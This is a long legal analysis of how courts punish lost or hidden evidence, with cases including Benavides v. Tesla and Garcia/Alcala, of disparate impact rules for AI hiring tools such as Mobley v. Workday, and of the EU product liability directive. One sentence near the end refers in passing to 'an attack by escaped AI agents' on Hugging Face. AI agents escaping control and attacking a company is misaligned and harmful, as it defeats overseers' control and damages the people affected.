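| Did the party fail to take reasonable steps to keep it? | No sanction under this rule | Continue |
| Is it impossible to restore or replace the data? | No sanction under this rule | Continue |
| Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the data? | Continue | Adverse inference, dismissal or default judgment allowed |
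| Did the loss prejudice the other side? | No sanction under this rule | Measures no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice |

A default judgment means the defendant loses without a trial on liability. The judge doesn't have to choose any of the severe measures, even after finding intent. Curative measures, which are milder, include letting the jury hear that the data is missing and stopping the party that lost it from arguing about what it contained.

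A developer can take reasonable steps to preserve records and still lose some. The preservation rules "do not demand perfection", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting-in-Part Motion for Sanctions for Spoliation* (2016). A developer that told its staff to save test results but lost some when a server failed would probably avoid sanctions, while one that left a 30-day deletion setting on for months after being sued probably would not.

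Many cases fall in the last row of the table. In a suit against AutoZone, for instance, the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada found that the company had lost evidence and that the loss had prejudiced the plaintiff, but it did not find that the company had intended the loss.

Companies rarely write down that they are deleting data to keep it from an opponent, so judges have to infer intent from the circumstances. In *Skanska USA v. Bagelheads* (2023), a construction company lost data from key employees' phones after failing to back them up. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, upheld an adverse inference because the company could not credibly explain why it had neglected such basic precautions.

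The plaintiffs in *Mobley* accuse Workday of failing to keep audit data from 2023 and 2024. Workday clearly had a duty to preserve the data for almost all of that period, because Mobley sued in February 2023. But the external auditor that received the 2023 data for the Spotlight tool may still have a copy. If so, the data can be replaced and Rule 37(e) allows no sanction for its loss. If not, the plaintiffs would still need to prove intent to get an adverse inference.

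### Disobeyed orders, inherent power and state rules

Rule 37(e) does not apply when a company still has the data but fails to produce it. If the company has disobeyed a discovery order, the plaintiff can use Rule 37(b) instead. The judge can then treat disputed facts as proved, bar the company from offering certain evidence, strike its defenses, enter a default judgment or hold it in contempt. The company usually has to pay the other side's expenses. Judges normally require willfulness or bad faith before imposing the most severe sanctions.

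Federal courts also have inherent power to punish bad faith that no rule adequately covers. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), which Sidley also summarizes, a magistrate judge described this power alongside the written rules. For lost electronic data, however, the committee that drafted Rule 37(e) said courts should not use inherent power to get around the rule's limits.

*Goodyear Tire & Rubber v. Haeger* (2017) shows how courts can use their inherent power when a party hides tests. A family sued Goodyear after a tire failed and their motorhome left the road. They repeatedly asked Goodyear for the tire's test data, then settled. Months later, their lawyer learned from a newspaper article that Goodyear had disclosed other tests in a different lawsuit, showing that the tire got unusually hot at highway speeds. A judge ordered Goodyear to pay $2.7 million in legal fees. The Supreme Court reversed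 the award because, without the protections of a criminal case, a court can make a party pay only the fees that its misconduct caused.

State courts vary more. IADC's *To Have and to Hold* (2023), a paper for defense lawyers, warns that conduct one court accepts may lead to sanctions in another. New York's highest court held in *Pegasus Aviation v. Varig Logistica* (2015) that negligence can be enough for an adverse inference if the other side shows that the lost evidence was relevant. California's rules matter for most of the ChatGPT injury suits. The state protects a company that loses data through the "routine, good faith operation" of its computers, but an appeals court held in *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023) that this protection ends once litigation is reasonably foreseeable.

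Florida has one of the most useful rules for plaintiffs. In *Public Health Trust v. Valcin* (1987), a hospital could not produce complete records of a patient's surgery. The Florida Supreme Court held that if a hospital's negligence deprives a patient of records she needs to prove her case, the hospital must prove that it performed the surgery carefully. If a court applied this reasoning to a developer's lost safety tests, the burden of proof would shift to the developer, which would help the plaintiff much more than an award of legal fees.

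### The missing crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car ran through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

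After a serious crash, the car's Autopilot computer normally packs its data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to Tesla. Tesla can turn the snapshot into an "augmented video" of what the car detected and what it was about to do. Benavides's estate and Angulo began asking for this material in May 2023. Tesla answered that it had found some video and log data but no snapshot.

According to the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Tesla said that it separates each snapshot into smaller files and indexes them by two identifiers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip. Tesla said it searched for both identifiers, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. In May 2024, Tesla told the court that it had no data beyond what it had produced.

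The plaintiffs were still able to recover the data because the Florida Highway Patrol had kept the car's computers. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker known as greentheonly examined a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory for the plaintiffs in October 2024. Within minutes, he found the data, which the car had marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash. Tesla had earlier proposed turning the computer on to check its contents. The hacker objected, and one of the plaintiffs' experts later testified that turning it on could start a software update and put the data at risk.

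The recovered video showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, while planning a path straight through the SUV. The plaintiffs used this to argue that the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending, and Tesla used it to argue that he would have had time to react if he had been watching.

### What the judge and jury decided

The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to enter a default judgment or to treat Autopilot as defective without a trial on that question. They accused Tesla of deliberately hiding the snapshot and trying to delete it. Tesla admitted that it had the data from the beginning but said its failure to find the data was an honest mistake, or negligence at worst.

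On April 14, 2025, Bloom found that Tesla had negligently failed to find and produce evidence in its possession, but she was "not persuaded that Tesla willfully withheld information or deliberately attempted to destroy evidence." She also found that the delay had not harmed the plaintiffs' case, because they had all the data three months before trial. She therefore refused both requests but ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' legal and expert costs connected with the snapshot and the video.

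Under this reasoning, the plaintiffs weakened their case for a severe sanction by recovering the data, because the recovery removed most of the prejudice. If they had failed, they would have had more prejudice but no proof that Tesla had received the snapshot.

The plaintiffs' account is much harsher. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* draws on trial transcripts to argue that Tesla deceived the police and the victims. It reports testimony that a Tesla lawyer told the police investigator what to write in his request for data and did not mention the snapshot. Thadani and Siddiqui report an engineer's testimony that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the company's copy. This testimony supports the plaintiffs' theory, but Bloom had already rejected a similar claim of deletion. Electrek also dates Tesla's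 production of the file to May 2025, which doesn't fit Bloom's statement in April that the plaintiffs had received everything they requested.

Only two claims remained at trial, defective design and failure to warn, according to Midpage's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2025). In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Because the $243 million verdict against Tesla decided only those two claims about the car, it doesn't establish that Tesla hid the data.

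The dispute may still have affected the amount the jury awarded. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a "significant impact on the verdict". In its request for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that Bloom should not have let the jury hear about the data. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that she upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it.

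Tesla might owe less even if the verdict stands. According to Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*, Tesla says the two sides agreed before trial to cap punitive damages at three times its own share of the compensation, which would reduce the total to $172 million. The plaintiffs say the cap is a multiple of all the compensation, in which case it would not reduce the award.

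According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit is pending, and the Chamber filed a brief on July 9 urging the court to vacate the verdict. Florida's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT, also supports Tesla, as do the attorneys general of Alabama and Georgia. They want the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

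### The Garcia and Alcala suit

Another Florida judge reached a much less favorable conclusion about Tesla's conduct. Nicholas Garcia, 20, and Jazmin Alcala, 19, died in September 2021 when his Model 3 hit a crest in a road in Coral Gables, left the roadway and caught fire. The car had been traveling at up to 90 miles per hour. Their families blame its suspension and the way its underside and battery respond to an impact. The case does not involve driving automation, but it resembles a dispute over AI safety tests more closely than *Benavides* does, because the missing records were Tesla's own test results.

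In November 2023, the court ordered Tesla to produce documents about tests in real driving conditions, including speed bumps and uneven surfaces. Tesla's lawyers said it had already produced them. In March 2025, five days before a deposition, Tesla produced 8,100 pages of test documents, including some on a "Sine Wave Test" that Judge Michael Robinson later described as simulating conditions very similar to those of the crash.

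Tesla's test procedures required staff to prepare a Test Incident Report, with photographs and video. In June 2025, its lawyers wrote that the company "did not locate any" of these reports. A Tesla witness then testified that staff could find them by clicking hyperlinks. In late July, four days before a hearing on sanctions, Tesla produced about 123,000 pages without file names or metadata, which shows when and how each file was created.

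In late October 2025, Robinson found that Tesla's claim about the reports "is not credible and appears to have been a willful and/or intentional misrepresentation," according to Electrek's *Judge sanctions Tesla for ‘willful’ and ‘deliberate’ violations in fatal crash lawsuit*. He also found that Tesla had deliberately removed the metadata to make the documents slower and more expensive to review. CleanTechnica's *Florida Judge Sanctions Tesla For Discovery Violations In Wrongful Death Lawsuit* (2025) quotes his order that Tesla pay the families' reasonable fees and costs, including their experts' charges for reading the documents. Robinson warned that further violations could lead to an adverse inference or the loss of Tesla's defenses.

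Tesla's conduct had already delayed trial from September 2025 to January 2026, and Robinson found willfulness, which Bloom had declined to do in *Benavides*. Even so, the immediate penalty was almost the same in both cases.

At a hearing in August 2026, Alcala's family urged the court to impose sanctions that would end the case, claiming that Tesla had repeatedly refused to hand over records of underbody impact tests, according to Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*. *Liar, Liar, Underbody on Fire*, a post on the openly anti-Tesla blog flyingpenguin, dates the motion for sanctions to May. According to the post, the family's lawyer said that Tesla had produced tests of components but not of whole vehicles on the road. Tesla's lawyer replied that the company had produced 9,000 testing records and blamed its failures on "copying errors, misunderstandings and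 false starts."

According to the same post, a retired judge acting as special magistrate recommended on August 19 that Tesla keep its defenses, pay more fees and face an adverse inference at trial. The family's lawyers say the jury would hear that Tesla knew its own tests had shown similar failures. That would help the family, since a defendant's knowledge is often the hardest thing for an injured person to prove. But the recommendation takes effect only if the judge adopts it. The post gives November 30, 2026, as the trial date. Law360's *Fla. Court Won't Halt Fatal Crash Suit During Tesla Venue Bid* reports that in October a Florida judge refused to pause a fatal crash suit, apparently this one, while Tesla appealed a ruling on where to hold the trial.

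### Whether concealment pays

The threat of sanctions probably stops many companies from destroying evidence, and in the Garcia and Alcala suit it seems to have led to the disclosure of 123,000 pages. But fee awards are a weak deterrent for a company with a very damaging test result.

Suppose that disclosing a result would cost the company an extra $D$ in damages. If it conceals the result, the plaintiffs find out with probability $p$, and it then pays $D$ plus a sanction $S$. Concealment costs $p(D+S)$ on average, so it stops being the cheaper choice only when

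$$S \geq D\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

If a concealed test result would add $20 million in damages and has a 30% chance of coming out, the sanction would have to be about $47 million, on top of the damages, to remove the financial incentive to conceal it. Legal fees for a discovery dispute rarely approach that amount, and *Goodyear* prevents federal judges from inflating the fee award to make up the difference.

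This calculation leaves out serious risks. Lawyers who lie to a court can lose their licenses, and a jury that hears about hidden evidence may punish the company for it. If even a quarter of the punitive damages in *Benavides* reflected anger about the snapshot, that would be $50 million. Sanctions tied to the outcome of the case, such as an adverse inference, come closer to matching what the company gained by hiding the evidence. The European Union's product liability rules take a similar approach when a defendant fails to disclose evidence. But federal judges reserve such sanctions mostly for intentional misconduct, and a large company can often plausibly blame a bad search.

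Sanctions also don't apply to records that nobody made. *Miami Jury Hears Tesla Autopilot Spotted Parked SUV but Did Not Brake*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that a Tesla engineer conceded at the *Benavides* trial that the company had kept no records of Autopilot crashes until March 2018, about three years after launching the system. The Coral Gables families could challenge Tesla's denial because the company's own procedures required a report. If a developer tests its models informally and has no such procedure, a plaintiff has much less reason to suspect that anything is missing.

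In each of these disputes, someone outside the company's control had to expose that records were missing. Goodyear's opponents had a newspaper article, and the *Benavides* plaintiffs had a computer from a police evidence room and a hacker who could read it. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that he could not extract the same data from a Tesla that crashed today. A family suing over a chatbot has no such computer to examine, because the model ran on the developer's servers.

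## Who must prove what in hiring discrimination cases

A plaintiff who can't get a company's test records may still be able to make the company justify its system. In a disparate impact case, the plaintiff has to prove that a hiring practice has an unequal effect. The employer then has to prove that the practice is justified, which is hard to do for an AI tool without evidence of how well it works.

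### Three steps under Title VII

The Supreme Court first allowed job discrimination claims without proof of intent in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma and passing scores on general aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and the company could not show that they had much to do with the work. The Court held that the requirements violated Title VII.

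In *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989), a case about Alaskan salmon canneries, the Court made these claims harder to win. An employer now had to produce some evidence of a business reason, but the plaintiff had to persuade the court that the reason was inadequate. Congress reversed that part of the decision in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, sets out the steps that have applied since then:

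1. The plaintiff proves that the employer uses "a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact" by race, color, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer proves that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a less unequal effect.

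The party responsible for each step has the burdens of both production and persuasion, so if the evidence on job-relatedness is evenly balanced, the employer loses. This is a much heavier burden than an ordinary federal presumption creates.

Software could make the third step easier. An expert with the tool and a set of past applications can change the passing score or remove an input, and see how accuracy and selection rates change. The developer's own comparisons of versions may supply the evidence, as in a defective design case, as long as the employer could have used the fairer version.

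### Tools whose parts cannot be separated

The plaintiff normally has to identify the part of the hiring process that causes the disparity. In *Davis v. Cintas* (2013), a federal appeals court rejected a challenge to a uniform company's whole hiring system because the plaintiff had not isolated the step responsible. But the 1991 Act lets the plaintiff treat a decision process as one practice if its parts are "not capable of separation for analysis". The Act's official legislative history gives the example of height and weight requirements used together to measure strength.

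The exception seems to fit an opaque model that combines hundreds of résumé features in ways its developers cannot fully trace. A plaintiff may not need it for the model itself, since courts have long treated a written test as one practice without asking which question caused the disparity. The exception matters more when an employer combines an AI rating with screening questions and a recruiter's judgment.

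But the plaintiff has to prove that the parts are inseparable, and software often records each stage. If the employer kept the ratings and the recruiters' decisions, an expert can usually separate their effects. The employer also does not have to justify the tool if it can use those records to prove that the AI rating did not cause the disparity. The exception is therefore most useful when the employer kept poor records.

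### The weaker defense under the age law

Age claims follow different rules. In *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008), a laboratory had its managers score employees on performance, flexibility and critical skills, with extra points for years of service. Of the 31 people it laid off, 30 were 40 or older. The Supreme Court held that the employer had to prove it had relied on a "reasonable factor other than age".

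Under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, an employer can defend a practice that disproportionately harms older workers by proving that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The employer bears the burden of persuasion, as it does under Title VII, but does not have to show business necessity. Under *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), it can also win even if a less harmful method was available. The Court found in that case that a city had acted reasonably in giving larger raises to junior police officers to match pay in nearby towns.

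A vendor's bias tests can still matter in age cases, because federal regulations list how far the employer assessed the effect on older workers among the considerations for deciding whether a factor was reasonable. An employer that never checked is in a worse position than one that checked and responded. Congress did not add the exception for inseparable practices to the age law, so the age-discrimination collective in *Mobley v. Workday* cannot rely on it.

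### A worked example

Suppose an AI tool decides which applicants advance to an interview.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Advanced | 300 | 180 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 18% |

The adverse impact ratio is 0.18 divided by 0.30, or 0.60. The usual benchmark comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under these guidelines, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). The tool would have had to advance 240 women to reach 0.80.

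A court will also want to know whether chance could explain the gap. If sex made no difference, the best estimate of everyone's selection rate would be 480 out of 2,000, or 24%. The difference between the two rates, measured in standard errors, is

$$z=\frac{0.30-0.18}{\sqrt{0.24\times0.76\times\left(\frac{1}{1000}+\frac{1}{1000}\right)}}\approx\frac{0.12}{0.0191}\approx 6.3$$

Courts often treat a difference of more than two or three standard errors as unlikely to be due to chance, following a footnote in *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977). A difference of 6.3 standard errors would arise by chance about one time in three billion.

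This second measure depends heavily on the number of applicants. If the tool had advanced 15 of 50 men and 9 of 50 women, the ratio would still be 0.60, but the gap would be only 1.4 standard errors. If a large vendor's tool advanced 30% of 100,000 men and 29% of 100,000 women, the ratio would be 0.97, above four-fifths, but the gap would be 4.9 standard errors. The Guidelines allow smaller differences to count as adverse impact if they are significant in both statistical and practical terms. A vendor's report that its tool "passes the four-fifths rule" therefore doesn't settle whether the tool has a disparate impact.

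An employer might answer that the men and women applied for different jobs or had different qualifications. It could not win just by showing that it eventually hired enough women. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state promoted a larger share of Black candidates than of white ones, but a written exam had first eliminated a disproportionate share of Black candidates. The Supreme Court let those who failed the exam challenge it. Applicants can likewise challenge a screening tool even if recruiters later correct the imbalance.

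### Validation studies

Once the plaintiff has proved the disparity, the employer needs evidence that the tool's ratings have something to do with the job. The natural evidence is a validation study. The Guidelines accept three kinds:

- A criterion-related study shows that scores predict job performance, or at least correlate with it.
- A content study shows that the test samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist.
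- A construct study shows that the test measures a trait, such as conscientiousness, that the job requires.

A criterion-related study suits most AI screening tools, because they look for patterns in applications rather than testing a sample of the work. Suppose the employer in the example hired 200 of the 480 people who advanced and compared the tool's scores with supervisors' ratings of those hires a year later. A correlation of about 0.14 would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but the scores would explain only about 2% of the variation in performance. The employer also wouldn't know how the 1,520 people it screened out would have performed.

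The Guidelines ask for a lot of detail. EEOC's *Documentation of impact and validity evidence* (2016) lists what a report on such a study should contain. Among the items marked essential are

- the race, sex and ethnic composition of the sample
- the relationship between scores and performance for each group
- the reason for the chosen cutoff score
- the alternative procedures investigated and their effects

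A plaintiff who obtained such a report would have much of the evidence needed for the third step as well. The employer should also keep each person's scores and performance ratings, and make them available to an enforcement agency on request.

Courts have rejected poor studies. In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court found a paper mill's study of its hiring tests inadequate. The mill had hired an industrial psychologist to validate the tests shortly before trial, and he compared workers' scores with their supervisors' vague rankings, mostly in higher-level jobs than the ones at issue. The case also shows that the burden of proof can lead an employer to create testing evidence that did not exist when the plaintiff sued, which a document request ordinarily cannot do.

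However, the employer chooses what evidence to offer, and the Guidelines allow it to use a vendor's study in some circumstances. They warn that a test's reputation or a publisher's promotional claims cannot replace evidence of validity. Judges have sometimes been less skeptical. Cen and colleagues describe *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's highest court allowed a judge to consider software that predicts reoffending, partly because of earlier validation studies, while acknowledging that nobody had validated it on Wisconsin's population. A New Jersey court was more careful about the DNA program TrueAllele, noting that its developer had written six of the seven published validation studies.

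An employer that relies on a validation study must let the plaintiff examine the study, but can still keep older, privileged tests out of the case.

### Missing records under the Guidelines

The plaintiff can't do the calculation in the example without knowing who applied and who advanced. Under the Guidelines, employers should keep records that show the effect of their selection procedures by race, sex and ethnic group, and check for adverse impact at least once a year. Those with large numbers of applicants may keep a suitable sample, and those with 100 or fewer employees have simpler duties. A separate, binding federal regulation requires most private employers to keep applications and other hiring records for one year or, if there is a discrimination case, until it ends.

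Under the Guidelines, an employer usually needs data on each component of its hiring process only if the process as a whole has an adverse impact. If recruiters offset the effect of a biased AI tool, the employer may have no figures for the tool by itself, even though *Teal* allows applicants to challenge it.

CDF Labor Law warns employers that a plaintiff or an enforcement agency may infer adverse impact from missing data. The Guidelines support this inference only for federal agencies, and only if the employer has failed to keep the data and employs fewer members of a group than the labor market would suggest. A private plaintiff would have to persuade a judge to apply similar reasoning, or seek sanctions for spoliation if the employer had the records and lost them. The Guidelines don't cover age or disability, so they don't directly apply to two of the three kinds of discrimination that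 Derek Mobley alleged.

### The federal retreat

The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) explained how employers should assess AI selection tools for adverse impact. The agency removed this guidance from its website in January 2025. In April, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority (Executive Order 14281). That September, the EEOC decided to close pending worker complaints based only on disparate impact.

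On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel went further and concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact, including the Guidelines, is unconstitutional because it pressures employers to make decisions by race. In its view, an employer only has to show that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, and tests are presumed to be job-related. It also thinks plaintiffs should have to allege facts showing causation in the complaint, before discovery, and should lose if it is reasonably debatable whether an alternative would cost more or work less well.

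The opinion criticizes validation studies in particular. It counts 34 essential items in the documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study, and argues that Title VII does not require that much. The complaint about complexity has some merit, especially for small employers. But the proposed standard is hard to reconcile with the 1991 Act, which requires employers to prove business necessity. Even in *Wards Cove*, which Congress thought too favorable to employers, the Supreme Court held that an insubstantial justification was not enough. If courts adopted the proposed standard, an employer could probably defend an AI tool by describing its purpose, without showing that its ratings predict anything.

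So far, courts don't have to adopt the opinion. Epstein Becker Green, a law firm that represents employers, says it is neither a court ruling nor legislation and binds only the EEOC. Crowell & Moring nevertheless predicts in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) that defendants will use the opinion's arguments. The opinion does not extend to the age discrimination law, because age classifications are less suspect under the Constitution than racial ones.

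The Guidelines appear to still be in force, though probably not for long. In June, the Office of Legal Counsel described them as still in effect. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, then removed references to them from its hiring rules. According to NT Lakis, that change took effect on July 31 and has limited practical impact on private employers. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent its proposal to rescind the Guidelines to the White House for review.

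The EEOC also wants to stop collecting EEO-1 reports, the workforce counts that the court ordered Workday to produce. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the commissioners voted 2–1 for the proposal in July. The majority considers the data unnecessary for enforcing discrimination law. According to Seyfarth Shaw, Commissioner Kotagal defended collecting demographic data because it supports impact analyses and validation studies. Ending the reports would remove useful background evidence but not the applicant figures needed to test a hiring tool.

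### Who can still sue

The retreat does not take away anyone's right to sue under Title VII. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private claims and claims under state law survive. A worker must still file a charge with the EEOC first, but can sue once the agency closes the file and issues a right-to-sue letter. State civil rights agencies and attorneys general can also enforce their own states' laws.

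Workers lose an investigator who can demand records before a lawsuit. In *EEOC v. Kronos* (2010), a woman with hearing and speech impairments had applied for a job at a supermarket that used a personality test made by Kronos. A federal appeals court held that the EEOC could subpoena information about the test's validity from Kronos, even though the woman had complained only about the supermarket.

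The loss is partly theoretical for AI because, even before the executive order, the EEOC had never brought its own suit over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Its main contribution was a brief supporting Mobley. Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC when it issued the 2023 guidance, still considers the underlying statute important. Her *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) calls traditional civil rights law "one of the few existing tools" for holding users of automated hiring systems accountable.

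### California's rules on automated decisions

California has moved in the other direction. Its Civil Rights Council's employment rules on automated-decision systems took effect on October 1, 2025. These systems include software that screens résumés, ranks applicants or analyzes interviews. The rules apply to employers and to agents that perform traditional employer functions for them, such as screening.

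Employers must now keep hiring records for four years instead of two. These include data that hiring software used or produced, and data used to customize it for a particular employer. The longer period helps plaintiffs, who may need more than the one year required by the federal rule to learn that software was involved. But the duty covers only existing data and doesn't require anyone to run a bias test.

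The rules do give employers a reason to test their hiring tools for bias. In a discrimination case, a court may consider evidence of anti-bias testing or similar efforts, or the lack of it. Relevant details include the quality, scope and recency of the testing, its results, and what the employer did about them. An employer that tested its tool carefully and fixed the problems can use this in its defense. If the employer never tested, the plaintiff can point that out.

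The rule also makes keeping test results privileged a bigger disadvantage for an employer, because it then can't easily claim credit for good testing. If the employer says nothing about its testing, the plaintiff may argue that there is no evidence of any, and the employer will reply that a court should not penalize it for asserting privilege. California's courts have not settled that question, though state law ordinarily forbids drawing an inference from a valid claim of privilege.

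### Testing evidence in five cases

*EEOC v. iTutorGroup* is the simplest of the recent cases about automated screening. The EEOC sued the online tutoring company in 2022, alleging that its application software rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant had discovered this by submitting two applications that were identical except for the birth date. The company rejected the application with the earlier birth date and offered her an interview based on the other. It settled in 2023 for $365,000, without admitting wrongdoing, and agreed to adopt new policies, train its staff and invite the rejected applicants to apply again.

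The applicant's experiment was better evidence than most bias reports because it changed only one fact. But it worked so well because the alleged rule was an absolute age limit, which is also why Seyfarth Shaw can leave the case out of its count of AI suits. If a tool only lowers older people's scores, an applicant who changes one detail and is rejected both times learns very little about it.

Arshon Harper sued Sirius XM in federal court in Michigan in August 2025. Harper, who is Black, says he applied for about 150 jobs at the company and received one interview. He alleges that its screening software uses information such as schools, past employers and ZIP codes in ways that disadvantage Black applicants. These are plausible proxies for race, but Harper infers their effect from his own rejections, and his complaint includes no selection rates for other applicants. The case does not appear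 to have revealed any test of the software.

The 2026 suit against Eightfold does not depend on selection rates. The plaintiffs, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, allege that Eightfold's software collects information about applicants and rates their likelihood of success from zero to five. They argue that these ratings are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law that covers credit and background checks, and under a similar California law. If they are correct, applicants have the right to be told about a report, see it and dispute mistakes. Eightfold denies that it gathers data in the way they describe.

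A win would give applicants information without requiring them to prove discrimination, but they would mostly get their own records, not tests of the tool. The federal law excludes "risk scores or predictors" from the file that a reporting company must show a consumer, although an employer must normally give an applicant a copy of a report before rejecting them because of it. The law also requires reporting companies to use reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy, so a claim that Eightfold's ratings are inaccurate could make its validation studies relevant.

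The Fair Housing Act uses a similar sequence of burdens, and two housing cases show how far disparate impact claims can get against the company that supplies a score. In *Louis v. SafeRent*, Mary Louis and other applicants who paid rent with government vouchers challenged a tenant-screening score. They said the score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants because it relied on credit history and ignored the vouchers, which guarantee much of the rent. In July 2023, a federal judge in Massachusetts let their disparate impact claim proceed, rejecting SafeRent's argument that only landlords could be liable.

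SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million, and the judge approved the agreement in November 2024. For five years, the company may not give landlords a score for applicants with vouchers unless an independent organization that the plaintiffs accept has validated it. This is the strongest testing requirement from the five cases, but it applies to future scores. The settlement did not require SafeRent to prove in court that the old score predicted whether tenants would pay.

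The plaintiffs in *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic* went to trial and lost most of their case. Carmen Arroyo wanted her disabled son, Mikhail, to move into her apartment, but CoreLogic's software reported a disqualifying criminal record based on a shoplifting charge that prosecutors had dropped. In 2023, a federal judge found that the landlord was responsible for the decision because it had chosen the software's settings. She also found that the plaintiffs had not proved a racial disparity among the people CoreLogic screened. They had no race data on applicants without a criminal record match, so they had relied on broader statistics about race and criminal records.

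The judge did rule for Arroyo on one point, holding that CoreLogic had violated the Fair Credit Reporting Act by making it too difficult for her, as her son's legal conservator, to get a copy of his file. That claim succeeded while the discrimination claim failed because it did not depend on data about other people.

### The cost of reaching the second step

None of the five defendants appears to have had to prove in court that its tool was justified. The burden on employers is heavy in theory, but a plaintiff must first prove the disparity, and the applicant data needed to do that belong to employers and vendors.

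Outsiders can sometimes create a substitute for testing records by sending an employer matched applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent sex or age. If a tool advanced 30% of one group and 18% of the other, they would need about 100 applications from each group for the expected gap to reach two standard errors. For a gap of three percentage points, they would need about 1,800 from each to reach the same threshold. The results would cover only the settings that one employer uses for the tool.

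If the employer never recorded applicants' race or age, plaintiffs can estimate them from real applications, but they still need a court to order the employer or vendor to hand those applications over. An employer can therefore make a private claim harder to prove by collecting little demographic data and keeping no separate figures for the tool. The Guidelines' inference from missing records could discourage this, but only federal agencies can draw it, and the EEOC has stopped pursuing the cases where it would matter.

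## European presumptions of defect when evidence is withheld

From December 9, 2026, courts across the European Union are supposed to presume that a product is defective if its manufacturer fails to hand over relevant evidence. American judges rarely do this, but American plaintiffs need such a rule less because discovery gives them broader access to evidence than most European countries allow. A German judge, for example, can order a party to produce a document that one side has referred to, which is little help to an injured person who doesn't know that a test report exists. Belgium's government has acknowledged that the new rules go beyond what its courts could already order, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

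The rules come from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a product liability directive from 1985. A directive sets out what each member state's own law must provide. The version that the EU's legislators approved, *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), opens with recitals, which are explanatory notes that help courts interpret the articles but do not create rules.

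### Software, injuries and claimants

The directive defines software as a product, and under the recitals this applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud. The recitals also treat AI developers as manufacturers. Character Technologies' argument in *Garcia* that its app was not a product would therefore probably fail in Europe. But information is not a product under the recitals, so a chatbot developer could still argue that harmful advice is only information. Courts may distinguish, much as Judge Conway did, between defects in an app and the ideas expressed in it.

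Liability does not depend on carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, as many AI developers are, the claimant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative in the EU.

Only individuals have a right to compensation, though heirs and organizations can claim on their behalf. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm. It also covers damage to property that is not used only for work, and the loss of data that is not used for work. Discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial losses do not by themselves give a right to compensation. Derek Mobley could not use these rules against Workday, and neither could a company such as Hugging Face after an attack by escaped AI agents.

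### Disclosure under Article 9

A claimant who has started a lawsuit can ask for relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal" after presenting enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. American plaintiffs can show plausibility with allegations alone. The European rule is harder on someone who starts with no evidence, like a rejected job applicant, than on someone who has the product and a medical record.

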